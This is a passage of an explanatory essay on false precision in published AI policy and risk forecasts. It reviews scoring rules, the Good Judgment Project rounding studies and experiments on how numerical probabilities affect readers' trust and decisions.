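# False precision in published AI policy forecasts and how to audit it

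## What makes the precision of a forecast false?

A probability forecast states the chance, from 0 to 100%, that a defined event will happen by a defined date. Its precision is false when the number is more detailed than the forecaster's knowledge, or the question asked, can support. Similarly, if a kitchen scale reads to a tenth of a gram but is off by five grams, the last digit is worthless. A second weighing can expose the scale's error, but there is no equivalent check for a forecast about 2030, so its false precision is harder to find.

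Recent forecasts differ in how much support their numbers need. In April 2026, Sempere (2026) published estimates in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* from a team of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes. They gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack or campaign would cause over $15 billion in damage within a year, and a 1.6% chance that one would push the S&P 500 share index down by at least 27% within ten trading days. In November, Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, described the probability that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030 as "similar to that of a coin toss", unless AI development is deliberately and substantially slowed. The quotations are from Faisal (2026), *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Dario Amodei, who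 heads the AI company Anthropic, sees a 25% chance that the future goes "really, really badly".

The 14% can rest partly on history. Sempere's forecasters pointed to three email worms of the early 2000s that reached the $15 billion mark. If those were the only such attacks between 2001 and 2026, the base rate (how often such events have happened) is three in 25 years, or 12% a year. The stock-market figure has no base rate to draw on, because no cyberattack has ever had that effect. It has to combine a guess at the chance of an enormous attack with a guess at how markets would react. Jurkovic's even odds need an argument about how fast AI will advance and whether people will keep control of it. Amodei's 25% needs the same kind of argument, but "badly" has to be defined first.

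### What the chance of a single event means

The probability of an event that repeats can be its frequency. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the annual risk of death by terrorism in the United States, which was 1 in 3.5 million between 1970 and 2007. A cyberattack forecast for next year will happen once or not at all, so its probability expresses a degree of belief. A forecaster who says 14% finds the event about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 14 red balls in 100, and should regard odds of roughly 6 to 1 against as a fair bet.

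John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both thought this illegitimate. Mill held that probabilities "are of no real value" unless they come from large volumes of reliable data, and Keynes wrote of such matters that "We simply do not know". A common reply, which Mellers and colleagues repeat, is that every event is unique in some way, so every frequency depends on someone's choice of what to count. For the worms, the base rate is 12% if the count starts in 2001, but none of the three falls inside the window if it starts in 2005. The reply doesn't show that the 14% is right, but it does mean that forecasters still have to use judgment when they have past data.

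A single outcome cannot confirm such a forecast, and can refute it only if the stated probability was 0% or 100%. If a $15 billion attack comes by April 2027, a forecast of 14% could still be sound, because events with that probability happen about one time in seven. The outcome would still help to compare forecasts. If a rival forecaster had said 28%, an attack would favour the rival's forecast by two to one, while no attack would favour the 14% forecast by only 86 to 72, or about 1.2 to 1.

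### Judging many forecasts together

A large set of forecasts can be checked for calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher chances to events that happen than to those that do not. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran the best-known forecasting tournaments, named both as the marks of good forecasting at a conference that Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reported on, using the statistical term "resolution" for discrimination.

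A forecaster can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. Someone who gives every event a 30% chance has perfect calibration and no discrimination. A colleague gives 50% to fifty of the events, of which 25 happen, and 10% to the other fifty, of which five happen. The colleague is just as well calibrated, but the forecasts are far more useful because they separate likelier events from less likely ones. Precision is useful when it improves discrimination. If events given 60% happen at least as often as events given 70%, the distinction between the two numbers is meaningless.

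Scores put both properties into one figure. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated chance and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. A 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it does not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. In the example above, the person who always says 30% scores 0.21 and the colleague 0.17. The logarithmic score takes the negative natural logarithm of the chance given to what actually happened, so the same 60% forecast scores 0.51 or 0.92. The two rules part ways on confident errors:

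| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% has a Brier score 0.17 higher than a forecast of 90%, and twice the logarithmic penalty. At 100%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

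Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes the chance is q but reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. A rule that used the absolute gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square would reward exaggeration. Someone who believed 60% would expect a gap of 0.48 from reporting 60% and 0.40 from reporting 100%.

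Published Brier scores can mislead when compared directly, because they don't all use the same scale. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, adds the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both the event and its opposite, so its scores run from 0 to 2. A 75% forecast that comes true scores 0.125 on that scale, twice the 0.0625 it would get on the 0 to 1 scale. Even specialists mix the two up. The 2019 chapter by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues prints the two-part sum for a 60% forecast but gives the scores as 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, when the printed sum comes to 0.32 and 0.72.

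A forecast's score also needs to be compared with the score of a baseline, a simple alternative such as "no change", the base rate or the current trend, which a useful forecast should beat. Beating a baseline is harder than it sounds. In 1988 Tetlock asked professionals to forecast events up to five years ahead, including whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Gorbachev. According to Mellers, Stone and colleagues, the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance.

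### Precision, accuracy and confidence

Precision is how finely a statement divides the possibilities. "14%" is more precise than "10% to 20%", which is more precise than "unlikely". Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happens. Confidence here means how sound a forecaster thinks the evidence behind the number is. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues) uses a fair coin to separate confidence from probability. Most people give heads a 50% chance with high confidence. Jurkovic's coin toss estimate is also 50%, but it rests on much weaker evidence. One good result on controlling AI systems might reasonably move it by twenty points, while no new study would change an informed person's estimate for the fair coin.

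A published range may measure how much forecasters disagree rather than how confident they are. Sempere gives "5% to 25%" beside the 14%. His ranges look like the spread of individual answers, since in another case he traces the top of the range to a single forecaster. Such a range can be narrow even when all the forecasters are badly informed.

Official documents also blur the distinction between probability and confidence. The US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election included a seven-step scale of probability terms but, as Friedman and colleagues note, used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had aimed to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". A reader cannot tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less likely or the evidence for it was weaker.

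### Three faults under one name

People who call a forecast falsely precise may mean that its number has more digits than the forecaster can support, that the question it answers is unclear, or that it has no evidence behind it. These problems show up in different ways, and rounding fixes only the excess digits.

One forecast in Sempere's newsletter may well have more digits than the evidence supports. The forecasters considered a pact among US states to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. They gave a 2% chance of a US civil war by 2030 if the pact takes effect and stands, and 1.6% if it does not. Individual answers ranged from 0.5% to 7% with the pact and from 0.45% to 3.5% without it. This overlap doesn't by itself make the difference meaningless, because the same people answered both questions and might all have moved in the same direction. But Sempere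 singles out one forecaster who went from 2.5% without the pact to 7% with it, so that person may account for much of the 0.4-point gap. Telling a 1.6% rate from a 2% rate by counting outcomes would take roughly 4,000 comparable cases, more than history provides.

A decimal point doesn't show whether a forecast's precision is false. An increase from 1.6% to 2% is proportionally the same as one from 40% to 50%, and any information in a forecast of a rare event has to be in the small digits.

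Asking the same forecaster again after a few weeks in which nothing relevant has happened can reveal unsupported digits, because those digits are likely to change. In the LessWrong discussion of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a commenter placed their own forecasts between those of two other people, then looked at the numbers again, revised the comparison, and conceded that the views "aren't that stable on reflection". Changes made in response to new evidence don't show the same problem. In the update, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 within three months. Forecasters should respond to evidence, but a shift of more than a year in one quarter is also a reason not to rely on the exact date. When many forecasts have been settled, a stronger check is the rounding test, which measures how much accuracy is lost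 when the numbers are made coarser.

An unclear question is a worse problem, because no amount of forecasting skill can make up for it. Amodei's 25% could cover human extinction, a permanent dictatorship or a very bad recession, so people who picture different outcomes can all agree with it. An auditor can test for this by writing out several possible futures in detail and asking independent judges whether the event happened in each. If the judges disagree, the number has no fixed meaning. Jurkovic's statement is clearer, but judges would still disagree about what counts as "disempowered" or as a "substantial" slowdown. Similarly, the meaning of a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 depends on how "rapid" is defined.

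Sometimes a forecaster answers a fairly clear question, but later reports leave out part of it. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) turned Jurkovic's estimate into a headline without the condition about a slowdown. That condition can matter a good deal. Someone who sees a 40% chance of a slowdown, and thinks it would cut the risk from 50% to 10%, puts the overall risk at 34%. Percentages that aren't probabilities cause similar trouble. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that 46% expect the ability to build the most advanced AI to stay with a few actors in 2035, and 54% expect it to spread to dozens. Those are shares of respondents, each of whom might be barely persuaded or nearly certain.

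A forecast's precision is also false when nothing supports the number, however round it is. Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend) put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, in a comment on a former colleague's warning that Fortune (2026) reported in September. The figure claims very little precision and the question is fairly clear, but a brief public comment doesn't show whether the number came from years of analysis or a general mood. A forecaster who states no basis for a number may still have one. An auditor can get better evidence by asking the forecaster which findings would halve the number, or by changing the question and seeing whether the answer changes. If the chance stays the same whether the deadline is five years away or thirty, it probably reflects an attitude. If the forecaster has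 a record on questions that have since been settled, failure to beat the base rate is evidence that the numbers held no knowledge beyond it.

### Words or numbers

Using words instead of numbers may avoid all these faults, but it can keep readers from learning what the forecaster's estimate was. Intelligence agencies have argued for decades about which to use, and the standard example against words is the Bay of Pigs. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. Among themselves the chiefs put the chance of success at about 30%, but in writing they told Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said they had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable, and the invasion failed.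 Friedman and colleagues draw the story from the journalist Peter Wyden, who found Gray still troubled in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures. The episode shows that the chiefs' estimate never reached Kennedy, though not that 30% was a good estimate or that he would have cancelled the plan if he had seen it.

Experiments suggest that such misreadings are common. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues cite research in which the middle half of people's readings of "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points. People also read the same phrase differently depending on the subject. To most, "a good chance" of being assaulted sounded greater than "a good chance" of rain. Tetlock says "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He suspects that vagueness is convenient for experts of high standing, because they can lose status by giving a number but not gain any.

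AI forecasts also use vague words for probabilities. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to work out how likely Anthropic considered its own prediction of very powerful AI. It found "we expect" in some statements, which suggests more than 50%, and "could" in others, which might mean only more than 25%. The Council on Foreign Relations asked over six hundred foreign policy experts about possible crises in 2026, and they rated a highly disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack on US critical infrastructure "Moderate Likelihood", according to The News' *Conflicts to watch in 2026*. Nobody can score that rating or say whether it agrees with Sempere's 14%, even allowing for the difference between the two events.

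Mark Lowenthal, in a standard textbook on intelligence, warned that numeric probabilities risk conveying precision that does not exist. He asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and answered that the analyst is "back to relying on gut feeling". The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". If analysts are also overconfident, and tend to say 95% where 80% would be right, a vague "likely" might serve the reader better. Decision theorists call the restraint Lowenthal wanted the congruence principle, which holds that forecasters should be as precise as they can justify, but not more precise than that.

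That principle is hard to fault, but it leaves open how much precision people can justify. Official practice has assumed an answer. Friedman and colleagues point out that verbs such as "we judge" distinguish about two levels of likelihood, confidence ratings three, and the approved lists of probability words seven, while whole percentages allow 101. Lowenthal's question about the difference between 60% and 70% has a literal answer, which is ten more events in a hundred cases. An analyst who says 60% when the true probability is 70% worsens their expected Brier score by 0.01 each time, which is small for one judgment but adds up over thousands. Analysts can avoid that loss only if they can tell the 60% cases from the 70% cases. Gut feeling may or may not be good enough for that. One can test it by taking a large number of intuitive forecasts, rounding them to coarser values, and checking whether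 they become less accurate.

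## How finely can people judge geopolitical probabilities?

Friedman and colleagues ran this test on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. The forecasters belonged to the Good Judgment Project, a research team that included Mellers and Tetlock. The team competed in tournaments sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Forecasters estimated, for example, the probability that North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date, or that China's economy would grow faster than a certain rate in a given quarter. They entered percentages and could revise them until the question closed. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and gave a random subset an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. Each year it named the most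 accurate 2% "superforecasters", and as a group they remained more accurate than the other forecasters in later years.

### The rounding test

Friedman and colleagues first computed Brier scores for the original percentages. They then divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins and moved every forecast to the middle of its bin. They used two bins to match the official verbs, three to match the confidence ratings and seven to match the probability words. Finally, they scored the rounded forecasts and compared these scores with the original ones.

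Rounding a 90% forecast to the midpoint of its bin gives 75% with two equal bins, 83.3% with three and 92.9% with seven. If the event happens, the score worsens from 0.01 to 0.063 with two bins and 0.028 with three, but improves to 0.005 with seven. If the event does not happen, 75% scores best. Because rounding can help or hurt any single forecast, only the average over many forecasts is informative. Rounding should worsen that average if the exact percentages hold real information, but may improve it if forecasters are overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of national security officials, notes that when Good Judgment forecasters said 95%, the event happened closer to 85% of the time. Moving those forecasts to 83.3% would have improved their average score.

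When hundreds of people forecast the same North Korean test, their forecasts all depend on one outcome, so they are not hundreds of independent trials. Friedman and colleagues therefore averaged the scores on each question before and after rounding, and calculated the percentage change. If the average on a question went from 0.160 to 0.200, the loss was 25%. This cut the sample from 888,328 forecasts to 380 questions, which makes the significance tests much more conservative. They reported the median loss across questions alongside the mean, because a few extreme changes can inflate the mean.

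### What rounding cost

The table gives mean results, with medians in brackets. Higher percentages mean that rounding did more damage.

| Group | Brier score before rounding | Official seven words (2015) | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 (0.121) | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, alone | 0.189 (0.162) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
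| Trained, in teams | 0.136 (0.100) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 (0.032) | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Rounding forecasts into two or three bins made every group clearly less accurate, including untrained people working alone. An analyst who writes only "we judge" therefore leaves out information that even beginners have.

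The official seven words did far less harm. Mellers, in *Returns to Precision*, a set of slides on the study, lists their ranges: 1–5%, 5–20%, 20–45%, 45–55%, 55–80%, 80–95% and 95–99%. The narrow ranges at the ends matter because forecasters used the ends a great deal, and 19% of all forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. A forecast of 1% moves to about 3% on the official scale but to about 7% with seven equal bins. That probably accounts for much of the gap between 6.1% and 40.4% for superforecasters. (The 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues prints the larger figure as 10.4%, but the original article and the slides both have 40.4%.)

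These figures, including the 0.7%, understate how much accuracy forecasts lose when they use words, because the test assumes that a reader takes each word to mean the middle of its official range. Real readers disagree widely about what such words mean, as the research on "possible" showed.

The superforecasters' losses look enormous because they are percentages of very small scores. Someone who gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.0004. Rounding to two bins changes the 2% to 25%, which scores 0.0625, an increase of more than 15,000%. The absolute increase is 0.062, about a quarter of the difference between a perfect score and the score for always saying 50%.

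*The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an early draft, used a smaller set of 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions. It separated out "lay-ups", forecasts of 5% or less made in the last two weeks before a question closed. With two bins, the superforecasters' mean loss on lay-ups was 80,756%. Their median score before rounding was 0.00021, so even a loss of that size changes the score on a typical question by a few hundredths. Without the lay-ups, the two-bin loss for all forecasters fell from 29.2% to 21.9%, so easy forecasts accounted for some of the result but not most of it.

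The published study also examined rounding separately in seven equal bins of the probability scale. Rounding reduced superforecasters' accuracy in every bin, by an average of 1.8% in the middle bin (43–56%) and 85.8% in the lowest and highest. Across all forecasters, rounding forecasts below 14% or above 86% worsened the mean Brier score by 3.4% but improved the median by 0.5%. Under the logarithmic score, it improved both, the median by 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters had given probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, and rounding made those probabilities less extreme.

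One objection is that a bin's midpoint can misrepresent the forecasts in it. If most forecasts in the lowest bin are 1% or 2%, moving them all to 7% makes them less accurate even if nobody can tell a 1% event from a 2% event. To address this, Friedman and colleagues also rounded forecasts to the average forecast in each bin. According to the draft, the losses in accuracy shrank for most groups but remained statistically significant.

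### How many distinctions forecasters can make

To find where extra precision stops helping, Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts to two bins, then three, and so on. B* is the smallest number of bins at which the median loss from rounding is no longer statistically greater than zero. Across 375 questions with enough data, B* averaged 6.1 bins, each about 16 percentage points wide, and it was above seven on 42% of them. They also calculated B* for each person across all the questions that person answered. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, each about nine points wide.

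Ordinary forecasters did much worse. In the 2015 draft, Friedman and colleagues report a mean of 3.81 bins across 1,714 individuals, or about 26 percentage points per bin. The published regressions give a similar threshold of about 3.6 bins for a forecaster of average skill who was never a superforecaster. Both figures are lower than the seven levels the official words allow.

The figures for individuals are better evidence of ability than the 6.1 for questions, because a question's threshold comes from many people's forecasts of one event. If that event doesn't happen, raising every 3% forecast to 7% makes all those scores worse, even if nobody could tell a 3% case from a 7% case.

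The study gives both sides of the argument over words and numbers some support. It contradicts the view that numbers in foreign policy are decoration, since using only two or three categories loses information for everyone. It also answers Lowenthal's question about the difference between 60% and 70%, at least for superforecasters, who can make distinctions of about that size. But it doesn't support an ordinary forecaster who says 63% instead of 60%. A skeptic could accept every number in the table and still defend the official seven words for most analysts, because a loss of 0.7% is small.

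Nor does the study prove that the last digit is noise. The formula for the expected Brier score shows why. Rounding a well-calibrated forecast of q to p adds (p − q)² to the expected score. If forecasts are spread evenly over a bin of width w, the average of that quantity is w²/12:

| Rounding | Added to the expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Two bins | 0.021 |
| Three bins | 0.0093 |
| Seven equal bins | 0.0017 |
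| Steps of 10 points | 0.0008 |
| Steps of 5 points | 0.0002 |

Even if every digit of a forecaster's whole percentages were sound, rounding them to steps of five would worsen a score of 0.153 by only about 0.14%. Detecting that in one person's record would take many thousands of settled questions. B* is therefore a lower bound on how finely forecasters can distinguish probabilities, and it rises with the amount of data. The small loss also means that an unsupported last digit barely harms accuracy, so the case for leaving it out has to rest on its effect on readers.

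People's probability estimates probably have errors that shrink gradually with skill, and people probably don't think in a fixed number of bins. A forecaster who finds 10% slightly more plausible than 15% may say 12%, and rounding discards that preference. Rounding usually adds error even when the estimate's existing error is larger than the rounding step, so the second digit can still be informative in a forecast that is accurate only to about ten points.

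### The habit of tens and fives

Forecasters could choose any percentage from 0 to 100, but they mostly used round numbers. In the published data, 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five. Mellers and colleagues counted how many different values each person used in a year, and found averages of 22, 30 and 30 in the last three years of the tournament. There are 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100, so people began near that level of precision and became finer with practice, though individuals varied widely throughout.

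A round number can be a sign of uncertainty. McMahon, Petersen and Rholes (2026), in *Rounding Up*, studied more than 17,000 inflation forecasts from people paid for accuracy. When the experimenters made the economy more volatile, the forecasters became less certain and rounded more. Consumers in a separate survey rounded less the longer they had taken part. Inflation rates are not probabilities, but if people round probabilities the same way, a published "20%" could be either a careful estimate that landed on 20 or a choice between 10, 20 and 30.

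A reader who sees a forecast of 23% instead of 20% can infer something about the forecaster's style, but little about their skill. Friedman and colleagues measured how often each person avoided multiples of ten, and expected those who did so more often to have higher thresholds. They found no significant relation once they accounted for accuracy, effort and training.

An earlier experiment by Mellers and other members of the project tested rounding steps closer to those people ordinarily use. Rounding superforecasters' numbers to the nearest ten points made them significantly less accurate. Other forecasters' accuracy did not fall significantly until the steps reached 33 points. Again, these forecasters may have had some finer information, but too little to detect.

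### Who gained from precision

Past accuracy best predicted which forecasters could make fine distinctions. In Friedman and colleagues' regressions, forecasters whose median Brier score was one standard deviation better could use about 1.6 to 1.8 more bins. This link isn't guaranteed, because someone could be excellent at separating likely events from unlikely ones but unable to make distinctions within either group. Coarse rounding would then lose little of that person's accuracy.

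Forecasters who answered more questions were also more precise, by about 1.1 bins per standard deviation. Part of that may be a statistical effect, because a longer record makes small losses easier to detect. The evidence on training is clearer because the project assigned it at random. One hour of training on base rates, common biases and similar topics added about 0.65 bins, and working in a team added 0.4 to 0.5. These gains are modest compared with ordinary forecasters' threshold of under four bins, and much smaller than the gap between ordinary forecasters and superforecasters.

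Education, numeracy, abstract reasoning and preference for hard thinking did not predict the threshold. The regressions held accuracy constant, so they would miss any effect these traits had by making people more accurate. The raw correlations in the 2015 draft suggest that any such effect is small. The threshold had a correlation of 0.08 with numeracy and 0.02 with education, compared with −0.47 with the Brier score (negative because lower scores are better). But participants needed at least a bachelor's degree, so the education result shows only that a doctorate adds little to a first degree. When judging a published forecast, the forecaster's record on resolved questions is much better evidence than their qualifications.

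### Volunteers, clear questions and short horizons

Precision was probably easier to achieve in the tournament than in most published forecasting. IARPA needed questions that judges could settle, so each one had a defined event and date. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and none covered several years, whereas some AI risk estimates cover decades.

Friedman and colleagues found losses at every horizon in their data, but in the draft the losses shrink quickly as the horizon lengthens. With two bins, and excluding lay-ups, all forecasters lost an average of 80.1% on forecasts made less than 29 days ahead and 17.4% on those made more than 83 days ahead. Part of this drop occurs because longer-range forecasts start from worse scores, so the same absolute loss is a smaller percentage. But multiplying the median losses by the median scores suggests that the absolute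 loss also fell, from roughly 0.03 to 0.02 on the Brier scale, so fine distinctions held less information at the longer horizon. With the official seven words, even superforecasters lost only 1.3% at that horizon. A forecast about AI policy in 2030 lies far outside this range, and the trend gives no reason to expect finer distinctions there.

The study also tested individuals' forecasts, not pooled ones. A team's forecast can be an unrounded number simply because it is an average. Averages also tend to be more accurate than the individual forecasts behind them, so they may support finer distinctions. Thresholds of four or eleven bins therefore don't show whether the 14% from Sempere's team should have been 15%.

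The forecasters were volunteers, 83% of them men and 74% US citizens, and the analysis covered only people who made at least 25 forecasts in a year. Friedman and colleagues expected professionals to do better, because they have more practice and stronger incentives. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* gives reason to doubt this. Its data are 63,130 probability judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than if they had always answered 50%.

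That study did not test rounding, but its figures can be used to calculate the effect on these confident answers. Saying 90% when the true frequency is 57% adds (0.90 − 0.57)² = 0.109 to the expected score. Rounding into two bins would change the 90% to 75% and reduce that penalty to 0.032. A vague "likely" would therefore have been more accurate than these officials' own numbers, provided readers took it to mean 75%.

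Replacing percentages with words does not fix the overconfidence. Some of the officials answered in the official vocabulary instead, and statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. A better remedy is to keep the percentages and move them towards 50%. The officials knew which statements were more likely than others, and this adjustment preserves their ranking, while coarse categories lose part of it. A random subset spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence and averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). Nearly all the improvement came from greater caution.

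These were quick survey answers, mostly about present facts, and more considered forecasts can show a different pattern. The same article cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which found that the forecasts were underconfident. We therefore can't assume that professionals would do as well or as badly as the volunteers, so an institution that wants to publish finely graded percentages needs evidence from its own forecasts.

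### Adding noise instead of rounding

Rounding has technical flaws as a measure of precision. niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, points out that in small data sets the score fluctuates as the rounding gets coarser, because rounding happens to move some forecasts towards the right answer. Very coarse rounding also pulls all forecasts towards 50%, which improves the scores of forecasters who are worse than chance. Equal bins also treat the gap between 96% and 99.99999% like the gap between 51% and 55%, even though the first is a difference between odds of 24 to 1 and ten million to 1.

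niplav therefore measures distance in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by the same factor, so that doubling the odds repeatedly takes a forecast from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89%. The method shifts each forecast by a random amount on this scale, converts it back to a probability and computes the logarithmic score. It repeats this with wider and wider noise until the average score has worsened by 0.01. A narrow band of noise at that point is supposed to mean precise forecasts, since a small disturbance was enough to damage them.

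The widths were 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's surveys, 1.28 for its prediction markets, 1.32 for PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions, and 1.19 for the forecasting platform Metaculus. niplav calls the units bits, but the worked example in the post uses natural logarithms. On that scale, a width of 1.50 lets a 50% forecast move anywhere between 32% and 68%. niplav acknowledges that the cutoff of 0.01 is arbitrary. A stricter one would make every data set look more precise.

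A more serious flaw is that the method's expected result doesn't depend on what happened. If noise is equally likely to double or halve the odds of a 75% forecast (3 to 1), the forecast becomes 85.7% or 60%. The average logarithmic penalty then rises from 0.288 to 0.333 if the event happens, and from 1.386 to 1.431 if it doesn't. The increase is 0.045 in both cases. For any other forecast, and any symmetric noise in log-odds, the increase is also the same whether or not the event happens. Someone could therefore replace all the outcomes with coin flips and expect the same "precision". The method actually measures how close the forecasts are to 50%, where noise raises the penalty most, so the figure for Metaculus is no evidence that its forecasters made finer distinctions.

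With the Brier score, the same noise worsens the 75% forecast's score by 0.028 if the event happens and improves it by 0.015 if it doesn't. But the noise also pulls forecasts towards 50% on average, so it improves overconfident forecasters' scores in the same way that rounding does.

Shuffling avoids that problem. An auditor can take all the forecasts between, say, 60% and 69% and randomly reassign them among the questions in that group. This changes only which forecast is paired with which outcome. If events given 68% happened more often than events given 61%, the shuffled forecasts will usually have a worse Brier score than the originals. If the originals score no better than most shuffles, the auditor has no evidence that the second digit carried information. With only a dozen forecasts in the group, though, the auditor would probably miss even a real difference between 61% and 68%.

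## Do numbers give a forecast authority it has not earned?

An unsupported last digit barely harms a forecast's accuracy, so the main complaint against it is that it misleads people. The US National Intelligence Council feared that numbers would make its analysts' work look more rigorous than it was, and critics who call AI risk estimates guesses presented as measurements share that fear. A number could lead readers to trust a forecast too much, and having to give one could make forecasters too sure of their own judgment. Experimenters have tested both possibilities on military officers, academic researchers and thousands of people online. None of these experiments used forecasts about AI policy, so applying the results to them takes some guesswork.

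### Numbers instead of words

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested how numbers affect people deciding whether to act. Participants read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. In one version of the rescue, some participants read that three American hostages were "likely" to be in a Syrian compound, and that special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive if they were there. Others, chosen at random, saw 65% and 80% instead. Everyone rated their support for the mission and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales.

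If numbers created an illusion of rigor, readers who saw them should have been keener to act and less interested in waiting. In fact, their support for acting stayed the same or fell:

| Readers | Proposals | Change in support when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials at the National War College | All three | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 199 officials at Air University | Hostage rescue only | −0.81 (significant) |
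| 1,458 people online | All three | −0.45 (significant) |

Readers of numbers were also more willing to wait. At Air University, support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

The drop in officials' support depended on the proposal. The War College group hardly changed its view of the drone strike or the aid. Its support fell clearly only for the middle version of the hostage rescue, by 0.92 points. The Air University group read only that version and reacted in much the same way, so the effect is probably real for that version, but it may not extend to other decisions.

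The wording may explain part of the drop. The experimenters translated "unlikely" as a 35% risk of wounding or killing civilians. But a review of how people usually interpret such terms, which Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in the same article, puts "unlikely" at 16%, "likely" at 69% and "very likely" at 85%. By those figures, readers of words would have pictured a 59% chance of finding the hostages and bringing them out alive (0.69 × 0.85) and a 16% risk to civilians. Readers of numbers were given a 52% chance (0.65 × 0.80) and a 35% risk, so they had good reason to be warier. The results still count against the idea that numbers make readers more willing to act, but they are weaker evidence that numbers in themselves make people careful.

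Both versions also told readers that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. Many AI forecasts reach the public without such a warning, and people might react differently to a bare percentage in a headline.

Supporting an action is different from trusting a forecaster, and two experiments with a total of 859 Canadians and Americans measured trust more directly. Some participants read that a fictional financial adviser had called a rise in a stock "unlikely" or given it "about a 20% chance" (25% in the second experiment). Others read "likely" or a 70% or 75% chance. All participants then learned what the stock had done and rated the adviser's accuracy, trustworthiness and share of the credit or blame.

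Giving a number did not consistently make an adviser seem more credible. After a low forecast, the adviser who had used a number seemed more credible than the one who had used a word if the stock rose (by 0.80 to 0.96 standard deviations), but less credible if it did not (by 0.46 to 0.80). After a high forecast, choosing a number or a word made no difference. The likely reason is that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so people credit the adviser if it is right and blame the adviser if it is wrong, while "a 20% chance" leaves open whether to buy. An expert who gives an AI disaster a 10% chance may therefore keep more credibility if it happens than one who called it unlikely. This would be because the number leaves open what to do, rather than because it seems rigorous.

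Policymakers have to use a forecast before they know the outcome. In earlier experiments on the same question, participants also gave their ratings at that stage, and credibility did not differ significantly between words, single percentages and ranges.

### Exact numbers instead of round ones

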